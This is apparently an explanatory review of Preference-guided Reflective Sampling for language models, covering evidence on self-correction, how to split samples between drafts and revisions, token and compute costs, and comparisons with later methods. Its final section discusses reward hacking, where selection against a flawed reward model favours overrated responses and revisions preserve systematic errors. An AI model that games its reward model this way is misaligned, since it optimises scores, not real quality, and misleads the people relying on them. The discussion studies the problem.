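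Kamoi and colleagues also demand that self-correction be compared with methods that use a similar amount of computation, such as writing many answers and ranking them. Huang and colleagues had found that criticism can do worse than voting when both use the same number of responses. When several copies of GPT-3.5 criticized one another's answers to GSM8K problems, accuracy was 83.0% with nine responses per problem, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote over nine independent responses. Ye and Ng compare PRS with best-of-N using the same number of responses and the same reward model, although they don't count the feedback.

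### When criticism is easier than writing

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed research up to May 2024 and found that models can generally improve a response when they have reliable feedback, but struggle to produce such feedback themselves. They found that self-correction works when checking an answer is much easier than writing it. For example, a model asked for politicians born in New York can check each name on its list separately, and a model asked for a sentence containing five given words can look for each word. Self-correction also works when a reliable source, such as a search engine or a program that runs the code, points out the errors. Fine-tuning a model to criticize and revise can work too, but many of the methods that did this used more than 100,000 examples.

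Some of the preferences in PRS are easy for a policy to check, such as whether a draft has references or whether a summary is longer than three sentences. It is harder to judge whether a response is "creative" or "in-depth", though misjudging depth may do less harm than misjudging arithmetic. Huang and colleagues limited their conclusion to reasoning for a similar reason. They noted that models can properly assess whether a response is inappropriate, and that earlier work had successfully used self-correction to change the style of responses or make them safer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) likewise argues that the effect of unaided self-correction depends on the task, and gives explicit constraints as something models can check.

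Checking facts is less promising. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), models are better at verifying facts than at generating them, but only during one phase of their exposure to the data. Other studies it cites found no such advantage, or found that models were better at generating. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that a model's own feedback can't supply knowledge it lacks. So a policy that calls Pteranodon a dinosaur, as one of Ye and Ng's did, is unlikely to correct the error when it reviews its answer.

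### Replies from 2025 and 2026

The title of Huang and colleagues' paper limits its claim with the word "yet", and later models do correct some of their own reasoning. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the reasoning of open models and let them continue. The models often recovered, sometimes by pointing out the error and sometimes by working around it without comment. Even models without special training in long reasoning did this, so Silver and colleagues suggest that such training amplifies an existing ability.

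These corrections happen while the model is still working on the problem. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that reasoning models checked recent steps an average of 19.1 times per solution and a finished answer 6.1 times. When a model corrected a recent step, the new version was more likely to be right than the old one. Checks of a finished answer are less useful, because in earlier studies that the paper cites, most of them ended by repeating the answer, whether or not it was correct. PRS asks for feedback only on complete drafts, so the evidence on mid-solution corrections has limited relevance to it.

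Small models still struggle to correct their own drafts without extra training. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer, especially in smaller models. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested small models with access to an oracle, on the reasoning that a model that fails with this help would also fail without it. It found little sign of self-correction in either ordinary instruction-following models or reasoning models. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) calls self-feedback brittle and suited mostly to large models. It has a large model write an abstract description of the task, which a smaller model can use to guide its revisions.

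Training can improve even small models' ability to check their own work. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained to verify their own solutions became much better at finding and correcting errors, while models trained only to write solutions improved little at verification and sometimes got worse. Strong models seem to need this training too. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes advanced reasoning models that write good solutions but often can't reliably tell whether they are correct. LongCat's developers added self-verification to the model's reinforcement learning and report that it learned faster and wrote better solutions.

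Ye and Ng didn't test PRS on reasoning tasks and acknowledge that a policy may have difficulty improving its own answers there. Selecting by reward would still keep a correct draft over a bad revision, but only if the reward model scored the correct draft higher. UltraRM-13B, trained on GPT-4's preferences, could give a high reward to a wrong solution that reads well.

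## Dividing the samples between drafts and revisions

PRS has a fixed number of samples, N, for each prompt, so every revision takes the place of a draft that plain sampling would have drawn. Ye and Ng arrange the samples in $d$ layers of $N/d$ responses each. The first layer consists of drafts, and every later layer consists of revisions. For a question $x$ and a stated preference $z$, the algorithm runs as follows:

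1. The policy draws $N/d$ drafts from $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$, and the reward model scores them.
2. The algorithm picks the highest-scoring response so far, $y^*$, from any layer.
3. The policy writes feedback $f$ on $y^*$. This step is optional.
4. The policy draws $N/d$ revisions from $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z, y^*, f)$, and the reward model scores them.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until there are $d$ layers.
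6. The algorithm returns the highest-scoring of all N responses.

The paper's pseudocode leaves out the selection in step 6. Anyone who followed it literally would never consider the last layer of revisions, which contains all the revisions when there are only two layers. The project page includes this step.

Because step 2 looks at every layer, the next layer revises the best draft again if none of the revisions has beaten it.

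By default, PRS divides its N samples equally between two layers, drafts and revisions, a setting written PRS(N/2, N/2). PRS(N, 0) uses all of them for drafts, which makes it the same as preference-conditioned sampling, and PRS(0, N) uses all of them for revisions.

### An example with assumed numbers

To illustrate with assumed numbers, suppose there are 16 samples to divide. Draft rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A revision's reward is also normally distributed, with a mean of half its draft's reward and a standard deviation of 0.9. Revising a draft that scored 2 therefore gives a response that scores 1 on average, but sometimes well above 2.

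When this policy revises a draft picked at random, the result has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.03, almost the same as a new draft, so any gain has to come from choosing which draft to revise.

With $n_0$ drafts and $n_1$ revisions of the best one, the expected reward of the best revision is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}E(n_0) + 0.9\,E(n_1)$$

where $E(n)$ is again the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives the results for several ways of dividing the 16 samples. For PRS(0, 16), it assumes that all the revisions start from one extra draft, which the reward model had no part in choosing.

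| Drafts | Revisions | Expected best draft | Expected best revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 1.77 | none |
| 12 | 4 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.42 | 1.99 |
| 6 | 10 | 1.27 | 2.02 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.03 | 1.98 |
| 0 | 16 | 0.00 | 1.59 |

Drawing only eight drafts lowers the expected reward of the best draft from 1.77 to 1.42, but the best of the eight revisions more than makes up for the difference. The best draft still scores higher than every revision a little under a fifth of the time. Counting those cases, the expected reward of the final choice is about 2.05. Plain sampling would need about 31 draws to match that, according to the formula in the first section.

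Results are nearly the same with anywhere from four to eight drafts, so an even split is a sensible default when it's unclear how well the policy revises. Revising a random draft 16 times is worse than not revising at all, because all 16 responses then depend on the quality of that one draft.

The average revision in PRS(8, 8) scores 0.71, about half the score of the draft it was meant to improve, so a user who asked for one revision would usually be disappointed.

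### Timid revisions

Now suppose the policy just copies the draft. Every revision then has the same reward as the best of the eight drafts, and PRS(8, 8) falls to 1.42. Half the samples add nothing, so plain sampling does much better.

A policy that makes small, safe edits does little better. If a revision keeps nine tenths of its draft's reward on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.2, the average revision scores 1.28, far above the 0.71 of the more erratic policy, but the best of eight scores only 1.57. The best revision matches plain best-of-16 only if the average share of the reward kept and the standard deviation add up to at least 1.24. The sum is 1.4 for the erratic policy and 1.1 for this one.

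The ideal reviser for PRS differs from the one for someone who wants a single corrected text. PRS benefits from a policy that makes risky changes to a good draft, provided that the reward model scores the successful ones higher. Training the policy to revise more reliably could therefore make PRS worse if it also made the revisions more alike.

### What the reward tests found

Ye and Ng's reward tests produced the order expected from the example. PRS(N/2, N/2) earned higher rewards than both PRS(N, 0) and PRS(0, N), so it's worth choosing carefully what to revise.

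They also tested a greedy baseline that repeatedly has the policy revise a single response, the highest-scoring one so far, and keeps the new version only if its reward is higher. This resembles *Self-Refine* with a reward model added to reject bad revisions. PRS(N/2, N/2) usually beat the greedy baseline as well.

The greedy baseline updates its starting point after every sample, so it can build on a lucky revision sooner than the other policies. But it starts from a single draft. If that draft is based on a misreading of the question, later revisions may repeat the error, whereas a policy that writes eight separate drafts has eight chances to avoid it.

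Depth raises a similar problem because, with N fixed, adding layers makes each one narrower. Four layers produced higher rewards when N was large, but at N = 16, using more than two didn't help. This may be partly because the first layer becomes too small. At N = 16, switching from two layers to four cuts the number of drafts from eight to four, which lowers the expected reward of the best draft by 0.39 standard deviations. At N = 128, the same switch cuts the number of drafts from 64 to 32 and lowers that expected reward by only 0.27 standard deviations.

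That can't be the whole explanation, because under the example's assumptions, four layers of four would reach about 2.2 and beat PRS(8, 8) even at N = 16. The example assumes that a third revision varies as much as the first and keeps as much of its parent's reward. Real responses probably run out of things to improve, or change less with each revision. The example is a reasonable guide to one round of revision but overestimates the gain from several.

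### Best-of-16 and best-of-32 on the benchmarks

Ye and Ng also compared PRS with plain sampling on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, using models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families without further training. Each method generated 16 or 32 responses per prompt, and a different reward model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, picked the response to submit to the judge.

The experiment left out both the stated preference and the feedback, so PRS can't have gained from a description of what the reward model favors. This makes the experiment a clean test of revision.

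PRS won all six length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval, by 2.2 to 4.1 points. It also won all six on Arena-Hard, by 0.2 to 4.0 points. Without length control, it lost two of the six AlpacaEval comparisons.

The two losses are somewhat reassuring. Correcting for length turned both into wins, presumably because plain sampling had selected the longer responses. If PRS had won by writing longer responses, the correction should have shrunk its advantage. So revision doesn't have to pad responses, at least when the prompt doesn't ask for detail.

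The table of results has no error bars. The standard error of a win rate is at most about 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 2.2 on Arena-Hard. Both methods answered the same prompts, so some of the noise cancels in the difference between their scores, but we can't tell how much without the results for each prompt. A lead of 0.2 points is effectively a tie, and a single lead of 2 points could easily be due to chance.

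The consistency of the results is better evidence than any single margin. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, PRS would win all six comparisons on a given benchmark one time in 64. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since they share prompts, a judge and a reward model. Even so, revising the best draft probably gives a small real improvement over drawing more drafts, though it's unclear from these results whether the improvement is closer to one point or four.

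### Why revisions can lose to new drafts

Later research on reasoning models at first seems to contradict this. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent answers (parallel sampling) with chains in which each answer builds on earlier ones (sequential sampling). In tests on competition mathematics and programming problems, with models including Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5, parallel sampling did better for the same number of answers.

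They tested three possible explanations. One was that parallel sampling benefits from a vote or a selection at the end, whereas a chain submits its last answer. Giving the chains the same kind of selection narrowed the gap on some programming tests but didn't close it. Even with a perfect judge picking the best answer, the gap remained and sometimes grew.

Another possibility was that the earlier answers made the prompt too long. To check this, Gu and colleagues filled the prompt with irrelevant code and had Gemini 2.5 Flash solve programming problems. Its accuracy was 62.2% without the extra code and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of it, so length was not the problem.

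The remaining explanation was a lack of exploration. When the prompt included an earlier answer, the models used fewer thinking tokens and often wrote nearly the same answer again. On one programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro's fifth, seventh and eighth answers contained identical code, although each attempt had failed the same test. On a similarity measure where identical texts score 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs averaged 0.88 when written independently and 0.96 in a chain where the model saw only its previous program.

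This is the copying problem from the worked example, found in real models. In another of their experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote one or more answers in parallel, with different numbers of earlier attempts in the prompt. More earlier attempts improved the answer when it wrote only one, but starting from the bare question was better when it wrote several and a judge picked the best. The earlier attempts raised the average quality of the answers but reduced the variety that selection depends on.

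PRS avoids some of this. The chains always revised the latest answer, whereas PRS revises the best of several drafts, and half of its responses are still independent. Open-ended requests also leave more room for variation than mathematics problems with one correct answer. But nothing in PRS prevents the policy from copying the draft, and the reward model can't reward changes that the policy doesn't make. Measuring how similar the revisions are to the draft would be an easy way to check whether copying takes up much of the budget.

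With better feedback, chains of revisions can catch up with parallel sampling. This happened for two of the three models when Gu and colleagues told the models which tests their programs had failed, including tests normally kept hidden. Each error message gave the model a reason to change something. PRS uses a weaker kind of feedback, in which the model is asked to find problems with its previous answer. In Gu and colleagues' tests, this did no better than "Please re-answer" on programming and did worse on mathematics.

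### When a good answer in the prompt helps

There is also a theoretical case for revising only good drafts, and it starts from the same mixture idea that explains the effect of a stated preference. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, treat a language model as a mixture of several ways of answering, some better than others. If $h$ is the history of answers in the prompt and $\tau$ is a way of answering, the model's next answer $a$ has probability

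$$\pi(a \mid x, h) = \sum_\tau \pi^\tau(a \mid x)\,P(\tau \mid h)$$

Earlier answers are evidence about which $\tau$ the model should continue with. Suppose one $\tau$, a careful way of answering, starts with a weight of 10%, and a particular good answer is five times as likely under it as under the others. Putting that answer in the prompt raises the weight to 36%, and adding a second answer of the same kind raises it to 74%. A good draft can thus partly replace a stated preference, without anyone having to describe what makes the draft good.

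Bad answers in the prompt also make more bad answers likely, so Yu, Di and colleagues add an answer only if its reward exceeds a threshold. They prove that, under their assumptions, this method can reach a good answer with fewer samples than any parallel method. The advantage appears only on hard questions, because on easy ones best-of-N finds a good answer before the earlier answers can help.

One assumption of the proof is that high-reward answers are much more likely under the best way of answering than under any other. If the reward model scores the wrong things highly, the history pushes the model toward those. The proof also treats the earlier answers purely as examples and does not cover asking the model to improve them, as PRS does.

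With two small Qwen3 models on mathematics and science questions, the filtered history gave better results than both best-of-N and an unfiltered history of recent answers. With 128 samples per problem, the unfiltered history was slightly worse than best-of-N on the easier problems of one mathematics test but clearly better on the harder ones. On three of the five tests, the other methods gradually caught up as the number of samples grew.

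The experiment most relevant to PRS kept the three best answers so far, whatever their reward, instead of all answers above a fixed reward threshold. This did worse than the threshold at every budget, and the gap was widest when samples were few. On a hard problem, the three best answers may all be wrong, and showing them to the model encourages it to repeat the mistake. PRS also selects by rank, revising the best of eight drafts even if all eight are poor.

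Adding a threshold to PRS would be easy. If no draft scored above it, the policy could draw new drafts instead of revising. Choosing the threshold would be harder. The reward model in these experiments scored solutions from 0 to 1, and thresholds between 0.93 and 0.97 worked equally well, while 0.90 and 0.99 were noticeably worse. A reward model trained only on comparisons has no such fixed scale, so a threshold that suits one prompt might reject every draft for another.

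The number of samples also mattered in *ReAPO* (2026), which tested a small Qwen3 model on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2025. One method spent the whole budget on independent attempts. The other made half as many initial attempts and allowed each a second try that took into account a verifier's verdict on the first. Independent attempts did slightly better at very small budgets. At large ones, retrying matched the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts with about 1.7 times fewer responses. The PRS benchmarks used only 16 or 32 responses, however, and the policy in PRS doesn't get a verifier's verdict.

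With newer models, the best split may move further toward depth. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared spending a fixed number of tokens on several independent attempts with spending them all on one long attempt. Splitting the tokens helped only when each attempt had enough to make progress, and newer models generally gained less from splitting. But a long attempt lets the model correct itself partway through a solution, which PRS doesn't do, so this result is at best indirect support for adding layers to PRS.

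### Letting the scores choose the split

PRS fixes the split before generating any responses. *DynScaling* (2025) also uses a fixed split, generating half its responses independently and using them to guide the other half, though without a verifier to score them. A fixed split is simple, but the best split depends on the prompt. If the first eight drafts are all poor, generating more may help more than revising them, and if one is nearly perfect, it would make sense to start revising it sooner.

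*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) introduces adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search (AB-MCTS), which uses scores to choose between drafting and revising. The method builds a tree of responses one at a time, either writing a new response or refining an existing one. To choose, it estimates a probability distribution for the score that each option would produce, draws a random value from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest value. Options that have scored well tend to be chosen, but an option with little data has a wide distribution, so it is still chosen occasionally.

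One version of AB-MCTS assumes that a draft and its revisions share an underlying quality, with random variation in each response. This is similar to the assumption in the worked example, but AB-MCTS estimates the numbers from the scores as they come in. If revisions of a draft keep scoring no better than the draft, refining it looks less promising and the search turns to new drafts.

On competitive programming problems, where the score was the share of public tests a program passed, AB-MCTS with GPT-4o beat both independent sampling and a tree search with a fixed number of branches at most budgets. With DeepSeek-V3, all the methods performed similarly at small budgets, and the best versions of AB-MCTS did clearly better only beyond 64 samples. An adaptive split might therefore help little at the budgets typical of PRS, because with 16 samples, much of the budget would be used to find out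 which option is better.

These trees branch between complete responses, as PRS does. Token-level tree search branches inside a response, extending several unfinished versions and dropping the unpromising ones. This can save the computation needed to finish a bad response, but it requires a way to score unfinished text. UltraRM-13B and similar reward models were trained on comparisons between complete responses, so they may score partial ones inaccurately. PRS avoids this problem by scoring only finished responses, and a revision can then change any part of a response, including the first sentence.

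Evolutionary search also works with whole responses, but it can build on several at once. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) presents Mind Evolution, which has a language model combine candidate responses as well as refine them. PRS keeps only the best draft, so it can't use both an excellent introduction from one draft and the only correct example from another. With a similar amount of compute, Mind Evolution did significantly better than best-of-N and sequential revision on planning tasks such as arranging a trip. Using Gemini 1.5 Pro, it solved over 98% of the problems in two planning benchmarks.

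Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, go further by recombining parts of unfinished attempts. They argue that best-of-N and ordinary tree search mostly find responses the model was already fairly likely to write, whereas recombination can produce responses that a single attempt rarely would. Their method also breaks a task into smaller goals that can be checked separately, so the search gets feedback before it reaches a full solution. Like PRS, it can generate training samples as well as answers for immediate use.

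Most of the evidence for these more elaborate searches comes from tasks whose answers can be checked, by running a program or comparing a plan with its constraints. There is no such check for whether a response is "informative, precise, creative". Combining the best parts of several drafts could still help with such requests, but the search would depend entirely on a reward model's scores to identify good combinations.

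Comparisons of parallel and sequential methods also depend on what counts as equal effort. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) finds that few comparisons include selection or verification in the same budget as generation, and that most measure the budget in samples, tokens or computing operations instead of money. PRS(8, 8) and plain best-of-16 both produce 16 responses, but PRS requires the policy to read a draft before generating eight of them.

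## What the extra sampling costs

PRS uses more compute than plain sampling with the same number of responses because the policy processes the draft again for every revision. Feedback adds more compute, since in PRS(8, 8) the policy generates it once and processes it eight times.

### Counting the tokens

Suppose a prompt takes 100 tokens, a response 400 and the feedback 150, not counting the instructions for criticizing and revising. With plain sampling, the policy reads 100 tokens and writes 400 for each of its 16 responses, or 8,000 in total. In PRS(8, 8), the eight drafts take 4,000 tokens. The feedback takes 650, because the policy reads the prompt and the draft before writing 150 tokens. For each revision, the policy reads those 650 tokens and writes 400, so the eight revisions take 8,400. The total is 13,050, about 1.6 times as many as plain sampling.

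Much of this reading is repeated. A system that runs a language model can avoid this by caching, which means storing the results of reading a prompt and reusing them for every response to it. With caching, plain sampling processes 6,500 tokens and PRS processes 7,800, or 1.2 times as many.

| Method, 16 responses | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total | Total with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1,600 | 6,400 | 8,000 | 6,500 |
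| PRS(8, 8) without feedback | 4,800 | 6,400 | 11,200 | 7,000 |
| PRS(8, 8) with feedback | 6,500 | 6,550 | 13,050 | 7,800 |
| PRS, four layers, with feedback | 9,700 | 6,850 | 16,550 | 10,400 |

PRS adds proportionally less computation when prompts are long, because both it and plain sampling have to process the prompt. With a 1,000-token news article, 80-token summaries and 64 samples, PRS with feedback would process only about 1.1 times as many tokens as plain sampling, even without caching.

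Input tokens are also cheaper than output tokens, because a model can process a whole prompt at once but has to write a response one token at a time. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* lists October 2026 prices for six models, whose output tokens cost between 3.2 and 8 times as much as their input tokens. At those prices and without caching, PRS(8, 8) with feedback would cost 1.1 to 1.2 times as much as plain sampling.

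The reward model scores all 16 responses under either method. UltraRM-13B is as large as the policy in Ye and Ng's training loop, so scoring adds the computation of roughly 8,000 tokens to both totals. This lowers the uncached ratio from 1.6 to 1.3.

Plain sampling could draw 26 responses instead of 16 with the 13,050 tokens that PRS uses. PRS(8, 8) was equivalent to about 31 plain draws in the previous section's example, which used assumed numbers, so it would still be slightly ahead with equal token use.

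### Recorded compute in a follow-up

*Multi-Agent Sampling* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, December 2024) reports the computation PRS used. The paper uses PRS with a single model as a baseline for the method it introduces, Tree Search-based Orchestrated Agents (TOA), which searches over responses from several language models.

TOA builds a tree of responses one at a time. For each new response, it chooses a model and an earlier response for that model to refine. It starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing at each step the option with the highest value of

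$$\frac{v}{n} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

where $v$ is the total reward collected through that option, $n$ is the number of times TOA has tried it, $N$ is the number of samples allowed and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term is the option's average reward, and the second is a bonus for options with few tries. With 160 samples and $\alpha = 0.01$, the setting for open-ended requests, the bonus is 0.032 after one try and 0.010 after ten.

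The chosen model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and TOA adds the score to every option on the path that led to the response. When the path runs through a model's earlier responses, TOA considers only the highest-scoring ones. It can also have a model answer the question from scratch, which helps when refinement no longer improves the responses.

Ye and colleagues tested TOA with five large open models and 160 samples per prompt. The table gives their results for translation into English and for AlpacaEval. The compute figures are in units of $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations and cover only the translation test. The translation score comes from a model that estimates quality without a reference translation.

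| Method | Compute | Translation score | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, Llama-3.1-70B | 3.5 | 83.24 | 47.8 |
| PRS, Llama-3.1-70B | 6.0 | 83.70 | 52.8 |
| Plain, Mistral-Large | 7.8 | 83.13 | 62.5 |
| PRS, Mistral-Large | 13 | 83.68 | 67.9 |
| Plain, five models | 3.9 | 83.35 | 58.6 |
| Refinement passed between models | 8.2 | 83.58 | 70.0 |
| TOA | 7.5 | 84.05 | 72.2 |

PRS used about 1.7 times as much compute as plain sampling with both models. Rereading a draft without feedback or instructions adds at most half of plain sampling's compute, so it can't explain the whole increase. The rest probably comes from the instructions for revising a translation, which are longer than many of the sentences being translated. When Ye and colleagues generated training data from ordinary user prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, PRS used $2.9 \times 10^{15}$ units of compute per prompt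 and plain sampling used $2.0 \times 10^{15}$. That ratio of 1.45 is close to the ratio of 1.4 from the token count for PRS without feedback.

It is unclear from the appendix whether these figures include the reward model. This matters most for the training data, because the reward model used there was about as large as the policy. If the figures exclude it, adding about 2.0 units to each method would reduce the ratio to 1.2.

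The absolute figures for translation also look low. At the usual two operations per parameter per token, 3.5 units would cover only 19 tokens for each of the 1.3 million translations, including the source sentence. The figures may be averages per language pair rather than totals for all five, which wouldn't change the ratios.

Whether PRS is a good use of compute depends on the alternatives. In translation, PRS with Llama scored higher than plain sampling with Mistral-Large and used less compute. On AlpacaEval, plain sampling with Mistral-Large beat PRS with Llama by almost ten points, so a developer who could use either model would gain more by switching models than by changing the sampling method.

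Combining models doesn't always help either. Drawing 32 responses from each of the five models gave a win rate of 58.6%, below the 62.5% from Mistral-Large alone. Passing each response from one model to the next for refinement raised the win rate to 70.0%, even though this method used the reward model only at the end. TOA's further gain of 2.2 points is small given a standard error of up to 1.8 points. Its 4.3-point lead over the better PRS result is more convincing. However, running TOA locally took more memory because Ye and colleagues kept all the models loaded at once.

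### Sixteen samples against thirty-two

One way to account for the extra computation PRS needs is to compare it with plain sampling that generates twice as many responses. Ye and Ng's results allow this comparison because they ran both methods with 16 and 32 samples. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Benchmark | Policy | PRS, 16 samples | Plain, 32 samples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
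| AlpacaEval | Mistral-7B | 27.19 | 24.85 | +2.34 |
| AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B | 35.05 | 32.94 | +2.11 |
| AlpacaEval | Gemma-2-9B | 58.40 | 57.61 | +0.79 |
| Arena-Hard | Mistral-Large | 79.3 | 79.1 | +0.2 |
| Arena-Hard | Llama-3.1-70B | 69.8 | 68.2 | +1.6 |
| Arena-Hard | Qwen2-72B | 62.1 | 63.9 | −1.8 |

These runs did not use feedback. Under the token assumptions above, PRS therefore processed about 70% as many tokens as plain sampling with twice as many samples, or 54% with caching. The ratios recorded for TOA's baselines suggest 73% to 86%. All these estimates assume that the two methods produce responses of similar length, and the 73% to 86% range also assumes that ratios measured on other tasks apply to these benchmarks. PRS needed half as many calls to the reward model.

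PRS won five of the six comparisons with less compute, but every margin is small enough to be due to chance. The scores are noisy enough that, for Llama-3.1-70B, plain sampling did worse on Arena-Hard with 32 samples (68.2) than with 16 (69.5). Without the length correction on AlpacaEval, PRS with 16 samples won for only one of the three models.

On AlpacaEval, doubling the number of plain samples from 16 to 32 raised the length-controlled win rate by an average of 1.8 points, while switching to PRS with 16 samples raised it by 3.6. PRS therefore looks like the better use of extra compute for AlpacaEval's simple requests. On Arena-Hard, which has harder requests, each change raised the score by an average of 0.9, but PRS used somewhat less compute than doubling the samples.

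### Comparisons at equal cost since 2025

Most later research that compares methods at equal compute deals with mathematics and programming, and much of it is unfavorable to revision. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared *Self-Refine* and several other methods with majority voting over independent answers, with each method allowed the same number of generated tokens. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. None of the methods reliably beat voting. On the harder benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7% with *Self-Refine* and 73.0% with voting.

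In five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, three rounds of self-criticism with *Self-Refine* generated about five or six times as much text as a single answer and reached exactly the same accuracy.

Mirzaei points out that counting only written tokens favors methods that reread their own work. In one such method, the model reads eight of its own solutions and picks the best. Mirzaei reconstructed the input and found that this method read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token written, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for plain sampling. Counting input tokens as well increased the method's largest deficit from 14.1 to 16.8 points. In the worked example for PRS, the policy reads about one token for every token it writes, so a count of written tokens would miss nearly all of the extra computation.

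These results don't settle the question for PRS, which has a reward model to reject bad revisions. They also use majority voting as a baseline, which doesn't work for open-ended requests such as essays. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) suggests how much rejecting bad revisions can matter. On 164 programming problems, asking a model to revise its programs took 2.7 times as many tokens, fixed four programs and broke 51, so accuracy fell from 95.1% to 66.5%. A perfect judge choosing between the two versions of each program would have raised accuracy to 97.6%.

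*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) also found that, for the same number of generated tokens, independent answers were more likely than a chain of revisions to include a correct one. According to the paper, each token also takes more compute to generate in a long chain, because the model has to attend to all the text before it. This matters less for PRS, whose revision prompts contain only one earlier response. Leaving out the older responses may not hurt quality. In Gu and colleagues' tests on competition mathematics, chains did slightly better when the model saw only its latest answer than when it saw all its previous ones.

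*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* gave revision the same token limit as drawing three answers and having the model choose one, but revision could stop early and cost about half as much, which makes the two methods hard to compare fairly. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 60 mathematics problems, one round of criticism and revision solved 80.0% at 9.6 cents per problem. Two independent answers solved 78.3% at 9.8 cents, a difference of one problem. Drawing three answers and having the model choose one solved 86.7% at 17.6 cents. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, solved 95.0% in one attempt at 10.3 cents, so it would be a better choice for someone who only wanted the answers.

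Some results favor revision. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that refining answers in sequence beat a majority vote over independent answers at the same compute, using GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2. Its sequential method weights the final vote by the model's certainty, which may account for some of the advantage. *CoRefine* (2026), which uses the model's confidence to guide refinement, needed 62 to 286 times fewer tokens than a vote over 512 answers and was more accurate in six of eight settings. But a 512-answer vote is an inefficient baseline, since most of the answers add almost nothing. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that refinement helped mainly models of middling ability and that the gains were small relative to the extra tokens.

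Yu and colleagues' reward-filtered history beat best-of-N with equal token budgets, which makes those results the most relevant evidence in favor of PRS. Their proof is less informative about compute because it is based on the number of model calls, and a call with a long history counts the same as one with none.

### Waiting for the draft

PRS also takes longer. With enough hardware, plain sampling can generate all its responses at the same time, so it takes only as long as the slowest response, as *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) points out. In PRS, the revisions can't start until the policy has finished the drafts and the reward model has scored them. With 400-token responses and 150 tokens of feedback, the policy generates 950 tokens in sequence instead of 400, taking about 2.4 times as long. Four layers with feedback would take about five times as long. TOA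 is slower still because it uses each response's score to choose the next step, and so generates the 160 responses to a prompt one after another.

A user waiting for an answer would notice this, but a developer generating training data might not. With 10,000 prompts, the language model can write drafts for some prompts while the reward model scores drafts for others. Total computation then determines how long the job takes.

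### Paying once or on every request

Ye and Ng's three training rounds used 30,000 prompts. With the token counts above and no caching, generating the responses would take 240 million tokens with plain sampling and 392 million with PRS. At the October 2026 prices of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, this would cost about $245 with plain sampling and $294 with PRS. These estimates use a different model's prices and exclude scoring and retraining, but they suggest that PRS would add about $50 to the cost of generating responses for a data set of this size.

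After training, the policy can answer each request with a single response, which takes 500 tokens in the example. Running PRS on every request would take 13,050, or 26 times as many. After about 31,000 requests, the extra tokens would exceed the total PRS used to generate the training data. A busy service would therefore use much less compute by training the policy than by running PRS on every request, provided that the trained policy's single responses keep enough of the improvement.

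For occasional use, skipping the training can save computation. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (2025) has a model revise its responses for up to five rounds with guidance from a reward model, and reports using a negligible fraction of the computation that preference training requires. Its prompts include a rejected response as well as the best one. From the second round on, this raised rewards more than revising the best response alone, but the model had to process a second response in each prompt.

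## What happens when the reward model is wrong

PRS uses the reward model twice, first to pick the draft that the policy revises and then to pick the final response. In plain sampling, an overrated response can be selected as the final one, but it doesn't affect the other samples. In PRS(8, 8), all eight revisions start from the selected draft, even if the reward model overrated it. Ye and Ng list reward hacking among the limitations of PRS and leave remedies to later research.

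A draft that scores too high is likely to do more harm when the reward model's error is systematic than when it is accidental, because revision is more likely to preserve the error. If the reward model overrates long lists in general, the revisions will tend to keep the list and may extend it. A revision will probably change a phrase that appeared by chance, and lose the extra score the phrase earned.

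### How selection favors errors

Write the measured reward as

$$r = q + e$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality and $e$ is the reward model's error. Choosing the highest $r$ favors responses with a high $q$, but also responses with a high $e$.

Suppose quality $q$ and error $e$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Of 16 responses, the one with the highest measured reward then has an expected reward of 2.50, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. Such a reward model would rank 75% of pairs correctly, which is about how often the reward model in *RAFT* agreed with people. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this overestimate to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

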